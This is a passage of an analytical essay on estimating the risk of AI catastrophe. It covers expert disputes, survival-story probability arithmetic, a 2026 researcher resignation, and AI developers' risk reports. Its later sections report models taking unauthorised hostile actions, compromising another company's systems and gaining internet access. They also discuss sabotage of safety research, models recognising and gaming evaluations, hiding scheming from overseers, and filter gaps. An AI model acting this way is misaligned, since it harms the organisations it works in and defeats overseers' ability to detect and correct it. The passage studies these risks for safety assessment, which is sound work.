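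Bengio and colleagues give no probability, but they explain where experts disagree. Losing control would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control and tend to use that ability harmfully, and people who deploy them where they have the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three conditions. Those who consider a catastrophe implausible argue either that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. "Implausible" is vague, and people might apply it to a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction, which would still mean 8 million expected deaths.

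The contributors' backgrounds make this account more credible. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the work, has warned about extinction for years. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share his concern. They also included Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and Arvind Narayanan, who considers extinction probabilities useless for policy. Advisers did not have to endorse every sentence, and the text carries a disclaimer that it may not represent any individual's views. Even so, the description of the dispute is probably fair to both sides, because people on both sides reviewed it.

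One of its more reassuring findings, that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, is already old because it relies on evidence published before December 2025. It also noted that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the length would have more than tripled in the following year.

### Researchers who dismiss the risk

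Some prominent researchers have dismissed the danger in much stronger terms than "implausible". Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". In October 2024, while chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea that AI would soon be powerful enough to endanger humanity was "complete B.S." LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe by improving it gradually, as they did with jet engines.

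In 2015, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning project, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison mainly implied that the problem was too distant to be worth working on. That is a weaker claim than saying the problem would never arise, and it becomes less convincing as AI improves.

LeCun's argument is about the danger itself, but it does not show that the probability of catastrophe is very low. An AI system with no desire to dominate could still seek control if that helped it achieve some other goal. Gradual improvement made jet engines safe partly because engineers could study crashes and try again, but no one could do that after an accident that killed everyone.

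Other critics object mainly to the attention that extinction receives. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argued that focusing on a rogue superintelligence could do harm by distracting people from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. They thought dealing with these problems might also reduce longer-term existential risks. This is an argument about priorities, and it could be right even if the chance of extinction were 5%. Richards holds a research chair at Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio also works, so researchers there evidently feel free to disagree in public.

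*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that criticism of the idea that AI poses an existential risk has received wide coverage in the news media but much less attention from academics. One exception is the philosopher David Thorstad, who objected to longtermists' habit of assuming a 1% chance of enormous stakes. Since 2022 he has examined the evidence for published estimates of existential risk in a blog series called *Exaggerating the risks*. One author he criticizes is Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 from climate change.

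Thorstad thinks these figures are far higher than the evidence supports. For example, a pandemic would have to reach even very isolated communities to kill everyone, and climate scientists rarely predict human extinction. He also sees a pattern in which risks that scientists can measure, such as asteroid impacts, turn out to be small, and concern then moves to risks that are harder to check.

Thorstad's most detailed argument on AI is in the paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which disputes the idea that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are vastly more intelligent than people. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. For example, keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Progress also depends on its slowest part, so faster software research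 may have to wait for hardware or experiments, and physical limits eventually apply.

If Thorstad is right, one route to disaster becomes less likely, but others remain. An AI system might be dangerous without being vastly more intelligent than people, especially if millions of copies controlled much of the economy and many weapons. Thorstad's criticism also works best against specific estimates. Even if Ord had poor grounds for putting the risk at one in ten, it would not follow that the risk is one in a billion.

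### How sure an optimist has to be

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other side by asking how humanity would survive. They describe four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too difficult, and nobody can build extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy us.
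- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI system that has such goals.

Each story has a difficulty. Scientific progress has been fast and well funded. A ban would need worldwide agreement among rivals who each want the benefits of AI. AI systems might compete with people for resources or resist human control. Oversight would have to keep working as the systems became more powerful.

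Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Let *s*₁ be the chance that the first succeeds, and *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₄ the chance that each later one succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed. Then

P(destruction) = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄).

If each of the four has an even chance, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Someone who gives each a 10% chance gets 66%, and someone who gives each 90% gets one in 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues consider 90% too optimistic, given the difficulties, and conclude that the risk is significant, "at least 5%". To stay below 5%, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI must be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if such AI were built.

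The same formula gives the confidence needed for lower risks. The table assumes that all four stories are equally likely to succeed and that destruction means the death of 8 billion people.

| Total risk | Expected deaths | Chance of success needed for each story |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | 53% |
| One in 10,000 | 800,000 | 90% |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 96.8% |
| 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 99.7% |

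The bottom row is harder to reach than it may look, because the later figures apply only in bad circumstances. People are often 99.7% sure of things, but for oversight, the optimist must be 99.7% sure that humans could control extremely powerful AI after scientists have built it, attempts at a ban have failed and its goals have turned out to be hostile.

A common cause could also make several stories fail together. In a race between countries, governments might refuse a ban while companies rushed their work on alignment and oversight. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a race so intense that each story has only an even chance of success. The chance that all four fail in such a race is 0.0625, so this possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.0625, or about one in 1,600, to the risk. Even if a person were 99.7% sure of each story in all other circumstances, their estimate would still imply 5 million expected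 deaths.

The argument has weaknesses too. Its time frame is a few thousand years, which makes a lasting technical plateau or a lasting ban much less likely than over a few decades. Its definition of destruction includes a drastic fall in population and the loss of human autonomy as well as extinction. For both reasons, the 6.25% figure is not comparable with survey answers about extinction by 2100. The paper also miscalculates the risk for a person who gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance. It gives a range of about 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

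The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the four stories leave out other ways to survive. For example, there might be many powerful AI systems, with friendly ones restraining hostile ones. If this fifth story had an even chance of success after the other four had failed, it would halve the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accepted that their method gives an upper bound but doubted that it exaggerates the risk by much. They compared it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away. The friend could have a reason that isn't listed, but this is unlikely if the list is good.

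This comparison is less convincing for AI, because people have far more experience with parties. It also does not fully support the original conclusion, since an upper bound cannot show that a risk is at least 5%. The method is useful because it requires anyone who calls the risk negligible to say which route to safety they are relying on, and how it would still work if the others had failed.

### How low the bar for a warning should be

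In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and criticising "fearmongering narratives". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, thought this irresponsible. Huw Price, a philosopher, had directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Matthew Connelly, a historian, was its director at the time, so both had a professional interest in the subject.

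In risk management, the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals apply this rule when they test many people with mild chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one patient with a dangerous heart problem is much worse than an unnecessary test. NASA broke the rule when it launched *Challenger* in 1986. The evening before, engineers who had designed the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets warned that the cold might make the seals fail, but managers overruled them.

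Price and Connelly suggested using the risk of a serious accident in air travel, which they put at one in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. They argued that nobody had come close to showing that the risk of extinction was that low, and that the editors of *Nature* could not have done so on their own. They took no position on how high the risk was.

Their limit of one in 10 million is lenient by Adrian Kent's standard, because that chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. It is also unclear what the AI equivalent of a flight would be. If each new AI model carried that risk, the total risk would grow with every release.

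One objection is that if the bar for taking a warning seriously is low enough, any warning will pass, however silly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an example in 2009, which he called Pascal's mugging. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal doubts him, but the mugger can always promise more. If Pascal decides only by multiplying the probability of the reward by its value, some promise will be large enough to make him hand over the wallet. Similarly, anyone could demand attention by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster.

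Price discussed this objection in a longer version of the argument in 2024. An answer follows from one of the rules he and Connelly had already proposed, which is to listen to people with relevant expertise. The mugger gives Pascal no reason to believe him, whereas many leading AI scientists have warned about extinction and often put its probability at several per cent. At 5%, taking a warning seriously does not require multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

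This reply distinguishes the AI warnings from the mugger's promise, but it relies heavily on expertise. Price and Connelly admit that the *Challenger* engineers had a much more direct connection to the danger, because they had designed the part that failed. No one has yet designed the AI system that people fear. A low bar for investigating a warning also does not justify every response to it. Checking whether a danger is real is usually much less burdensome than a worldwide ban, and banning a useful technology could itself lead to deaths.

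### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within two days.

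Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon argued the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but did not accuse them of faking it. Coxon also argued that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

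With 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance means 800 million expected deaths. But Hubinger's number is a personal estimate, as Stanciuc stresses, and Hubinger gave no derivation for it in his short post. His agreement with Coxon is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be, because the two men worked for the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments. Hubinger's reply also cannot confirm Coxon's statement about what "the people building AI" believe, because that statement covers thousands of people.

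Some people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. Coxon had less reason than most to do this, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested. Hubinger still worked there, but telling the public that his employer had no plan seems unlikely to help it. These facts make it more likely that both men were sincere. Sincere estimates can still be wrong, and people who choose to work on preventing an AI disaster are more likely than others to expect one.

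The computer scientist Cal Newport was more shocked by Hubinger's reply than by the resignation (Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). He recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months from runaway self-improvement. That alarm was false, or at least very early, so working at a leading laboratory does not make a person's forecasts reliable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people had just discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss odds of catastrophe of 10%, 20% or more. Surveys had published such figures for years, but far fewer people had noticed them.

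### Specialists who changed their minds about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, biologists gave a different kind of warning, about mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images, and life uses only one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but some synthetic biologists had been working towards it, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror molecules might make longer-lasting drugs.

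In an article in *Science*, 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, which could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Viruses and other organisms that normally kill bacteria might be unable to attack it, and it could still grow on nutrients that have no handedness. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe, and they thought that creating them was probably at least a decade away.

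This group meets Miller's conditions better than the signatories of most AI statements. It included immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists as well as synthetic biologists, and its members drew on separate evidence about immunity, ecology and the feasibility of building a mirror cell. Some had a personal stake in the opposite conclusion. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, for example, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up the work. The group wrote that its members had doubted the danger before they studied it. It also published a technical report of about 300 pages that other biologists could check for errors.

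The warning may still be wrong, since nobody can test it without making something close to the organism it describes. Mirror bacteria might grow too slowly to do much harm, or immune systems might cope better than predicted. But the case also shows how easily experts can give a reassuring answer that depends on a question nobody has studied. If a government had asked the same synthetic biologists about mirror cells in 2019, they might well have said the risk was negligible. They knew how to build cells, but the danger depended on immunology and ecology, and few of them had yet asked specialists in those fields.

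## AI developers' own assessments of their deployed systems

AI developers have evidence that most signatories of public statements lack, because they train the models, test them before release and see how people use them. Since October 2025 Anthropic has published assessments of whether its Claude models might contribute to a catastrophe, and in 2026 OpenAI introduced written safety arguments for its models. These documents cover particular systems, and outsiders can at least partly check their reasoning.

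### Anthropic's ratings

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models Anthropic had in use in summer 2025. Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean that a model, on its own initiative, uses its access inside an organisation in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by distorting the results of safety research. Anthropic has since repeated the assessment for newer models and extended it to other dangers. The table gives the wording of the pilot, the February *Risk Report* (2026), the April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) and a second general report from August. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.

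| Date | Danger | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Sabotage, mainly by Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | Automated research and development | "Very low" |
| February 2026 | Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | "Very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |
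| April 2026 | Misalignment of Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | "low" |
| August 2026 | Automated research and development | "low" |

None of these ratings is a number, so they are hard to compare with the thresholds Kent discussed. According to a footnote in the February report, Anthropic concentrates on sabotage that would make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. The superforecasters in the persuasion tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Raising that by half would add 0.19 percentage points, or about 15 million expected deaths. If such sabotage had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, the expected deaths from it would be about 15,000. Its chance would have to be less than one in 15 million to bring that figure below one, yet either probability could reasonably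 be called "very low".

Anthropic corrected its alignment rating from "low" to "very low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a document published with the models. Readers of the uncorrected version had no figure they could have used to detect the mistake.

Anthropic does not claim that the risk of sabotage is negligible. In February it defended its work on the grounds that developing and releasing the models passes "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because this keeps the company in a position to do useful things. Anthropic weighed these benefits itself, and it earns its revenue from the models. As Kent argued about colliders, benefits can justify taking a risk without making it negligible.

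Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic later attributed the change to its "increased uncertainty" after developers disclosed incidents during cybersecurity tests. According to a news article on Webull, the company thought its arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose "low" because it was less certain. Ord and colleagues' formula likewise gives a higher risk estimate when confidence in an argument for low risk falls.

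### Claims that a model lacks the ability

If a model cannot do something dangerous, its aims and its users' intentions hardly matter. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in February when it judged that Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research and could not yet help a well-resourced group make new kinds of weapons.

Developers support claims that a risk is negligible with capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. A poor result is evidence that a model can't do something only if the testers got its best performance. Anthropic's record of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 admission that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Users may also connect a model to better tools after its release, which could let it do more than it did in testing.

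Tests also stop measuring improvement once a model gets nearly everything right, and developers then have to rely on judgement instead. Anthropic wrote in February that confidently ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated research had become "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. By August, its most concrete tests had stopped measuring gains in its models' abilities, and it was less confident in its conclusion than before.

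METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating of the risk from automated research as "very low". Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if all 16 had agreed, by the rule of three almost a fifth of their colleagues could still have disagreed, and people at one company are likely to share some of the same mistakes. METR criticised the evidence for the rating, so the risk may still have been very low.

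### How quickly such claims expire

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures cybersecurity ability by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models then exceeded its projections. If a model can handle tasks only a quarter as long as those a dangerous model could complete, its successors would close that gap in 16 months at the earlier rate and in a little over nine months at the later one.

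The institute also builds simulated computer networks and tests whether a model can compromise a whole one by itself. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations, after Claude Mythos Preview (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). On 1 December 2026, the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded on that network.

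The result does not show that either model could do the same to a well-defended company, because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. These same conditions made the earlier failures reassuring, since a model that cannot compromise an undefended network will probably not compromise a defended one. Once a model succeeds, assessors lose that reassurance and need harder tests to find its limits.

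*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, found a similar jump. On the same hard challenges, the success rate rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category, which supports a new claim that models cannot solve them, though a later model may disprove it.

The old claim about GPT-5.6 Sol is still true of that model, but it no longer helps establish whether AI in general can do the task. OpenAI had stopped relying on inability to argue that Astra was safe by 1 September, when *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at that level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, even during development, so the safety case must rest on those safeguards.

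### Claims that safeguards would stop misuse

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and use separate classifier programs to screen conversations and block harmful ones. They also vet users who need exemptions and try to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic already depends heavily on these measures for biological risks. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 fell below its threshold for helping to make new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

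A safeguard can fail because it is not running, as well as because a user finds a way around it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from the August report. Anthropic first released models with its blocking classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, which presumably reduced the danger.

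The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible" and listed the classifiers among its protections. Tests of how well a classifier recognises dangerous requests could not have revealed the gap. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the model behind the assessment was inadequate because it assumed that the classifiers always ran.

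Some made-up numbers indicate how much such a gap can matter. Suppose a classifier misses one dangerous request in 1,000 when it is running, but 1% of dangerous requests arrive where it is not. The share that gets through is

(0.99 × 0.001) + 0.01 ≈ 1.1%,

or about 11 times the classifier's own error rate. A perfect classifier would reduce this only to 1%. Theft of a model would be a more complete common-cause failure, since a thief could run it without the classifier, the monitoring or the vetting of users.

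### Claims that a model has no harmful aims

Safeguards against misuse offer little protection if the model itself is the source of the danger. Developers therefore look for signs of harmful aims by putting models in simulated situations where they could misbehave, reading their written reasoning, and studying their internal workings.

AI developers' own assessments find misbehaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe frontier models that covertly changed code and helped users commit fraud in high-stakes simulations. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised hostile actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that during internal tests its models had gone beyond their intended limits and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face.

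Anthropic wrote that it did not believe Opus 4.6 had "dangerous coherent goals", meaning harmful aims that the model would pursue consistently across many situations. This is a narrower claim than saying that the model does not behave badly. A model without such goals might still break rules because it is trying too hard to finish a task, and this could seriously harm an organisation that gives it a great deal of access.

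If a model recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result, the test is weaker evidence of the model's aims. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The experiment shows that models could often tell the difference when asked, but not that they notice unprompted or behave better when they do. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests.

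How much this matters depends on how many harmful models would pass. Suppose an assessor starts with a 1% chance that a model has harmful aims, and the tests would expose such a model 90% of the time. After a clean result, the chance falls to

(0.01 × 0.1) ÷ (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.1%.

If there is also an even chance that a harmful model would recognise the tests and behave well, the tests miss it 55% of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance that the model is harmful from 1% to only about 0.55%. If a harmful model would always recognise the tests, the chance stays at 1%. Lowering it to one in a million would require tests that miss a harmful model no more than about once in 10,000 times. Running more tests of the same kind would not achieve this, because a model that recognised one would probably recognise the others.

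Anthropic based much of the argument in its August report on the claim that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without leaving evidence. If that claim is true, observing no scheming is good evidence that none occurred. Several of the report's other claims also treat a lack of evidence as a sign of safety, so they would all weaken if this one were false. Testing models for evaluation awareness and examining their internals can help support the claim, but the report's lines of argument are still less independent than they look.

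Developers also argue that a new model is low-risk by comparing it with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, says that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had rated as very low in alignment risk, and that it showed no new worrying tendencies. A comparison avoids repeating the whole assessment, but, as with Gryphon's relative risks for altered viruses, the result can be no more reliable than the baseline estimate. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its general rating for misalignment risk to "low".

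### Claims from uneventful use

METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and this time agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". The reviewers considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. They said they were more confident in the conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability.

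By the rule of three, a period without a catastrophe gives very little reassurance about the next period of the same length. Counting conversations instead of weeks makes the sample look larger, but a billion safe conversations could still be followed by three disasters in the next billion.

METR's inference is better than this because it also covers less serious events. If a model were prone to sabotage, people would probably see clumsy or minor attempts before a successful major one, and millions of users had many opportunities to notice them. The inference would fail if the harm were slow to appear. Anthropic's definition of sabotage includes actions that only raise the risk of a later catastrophe, such as distorting safety research, and these might look like ordinary mistakes for months or years.

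Evidence from use also arrives too late to justify releasing a model. METR could cite those weeks of use only because Anthropic had already taken the risk of releasing the model. A developer can reduce this problem by releasing a model in stages, first to its own staff and then to a few outsiders, but the evidence from each stage covers only the kind of access people had at that stage.

### Safety cases and confidence in them

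To make such arguments more systematic, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". It thought matching the rigour of safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard, because models can become more complex in unexpected ways as their abilities grow.

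Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company had put part of this into practice. OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires a review before staff use a research model, and another before release. It keeps models in isolated environments during research, adds alignment tests and close monitoring for staff use, and adds protections against misuse for public release. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

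A figure such as 35 seconds is useful in a safety case because engineers can test it, but it supports only one step of the argument. Somebody must first detect the problem and give the order, and the harm must not already have happened. To call the overall risk low, an assessor must combine confidence in all these steps.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to put numbers on their confidence in an argument that a model lacked the ability to help with cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building safety cases, which requires assessors to look for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false. They found it hard to quantify their confidence, but trying to do so helped them improve the argument. To make estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models give and revise probabilities over several rounds, as an expert panel would. This makes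 the procedure transparent, but the models are no more independent of one another than those in Kauk's survey.

The chance that at least one part of an argument fails is no greater than the sum of the chances that each part fails, whether or not the failures are related. To show with this bound that a seven-part argument has less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a developer would have to show that the average chance of failure per part is below one in seven million. No survey of staff or set of model tests could establish that.

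A doubt of 5% about a safety case does not mean a 5% chance of disaster. Suppose a catastrophe would have a one-in-1,000 chance of happening if the case were wrong. The added risk is

0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵,

or 400,000 expected deaths if everyone would die. Even a developer with 95% confidence in its safety case would have to give separate reasons why failure would probably be harmless before calling the risk negligible.

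Critics doubt that assessors should calculate confidence this way. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA (2017), in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, reviewed existing methods and showed that they could give implausible results. Supporters had usually illustrated their methods with an example that gave a sensible-looking answer, and had rarely tested whether systems with high scores were safe. Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of this criticism, and want assessors to establish that an argument is logically sound before they use probabilities to judge its strength. That prevents a high score from hiding a gap in the reasoning, but assessors still cannot check the scores against known outcomes, because no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

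Outside review can expose weak steps in an assessment without putting a number on the risk. METR's two reviews reached opposite verdicts on how well Anthropic had supported its February claims, so reviewers with access to confidential material do not simply approve what they are given. But such review is not automatic. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request an external review, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that nobody had requested one for the August report.

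### One model, a few months, and AI as a whole

These assessments go out of date quickly. For the pilot, Anthropic (2025) relied mainly on evidence up to 20 August 2025 and published its conclusions on 28 October. The general report of August 2026 described the situation as of 15 July, before the release of Opus 5. Outside assessments have similar limits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers a single month.

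Evan Hubinger, an internal reviewer of the pilot report, later put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His estimate is consistent with the report's rating of "very low" because the report covered what models from the summer of 2025 might do on their own initiative, while he was estimating the risk from everything AI might do in that decade, including systems not yet built.

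Small risks can add up even if none of them grows. Suppose ten companies each have a model in use, and each model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any six months. Over ten years that makes 200 separate risks, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%.

The total risk rises much faster if the models become more dangerous. If the risk for the whole industry is one in a million in the first six months and doubles every six months, the total after five years is still only about one in 1,000. In the last six months of the tenth year, the risk is more than 50%. Nobody knows whether danger will grow like this, and better safeguards might make it fall. So the first assessment could be correct at one in a million and still be almost no help in estimating the risk over the decade.

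Anthropic recognises part of this problem by assessing its risk in two ways. Its "marginal" risk is what its models add to the danger from other companies' models. The "absolute" risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The two can differ greatly. If five companies offer models that are equally useful to an attacker, removing any one would change little, so each company could truthfully call its marginal risk very low even though the attacker has the help of all five.
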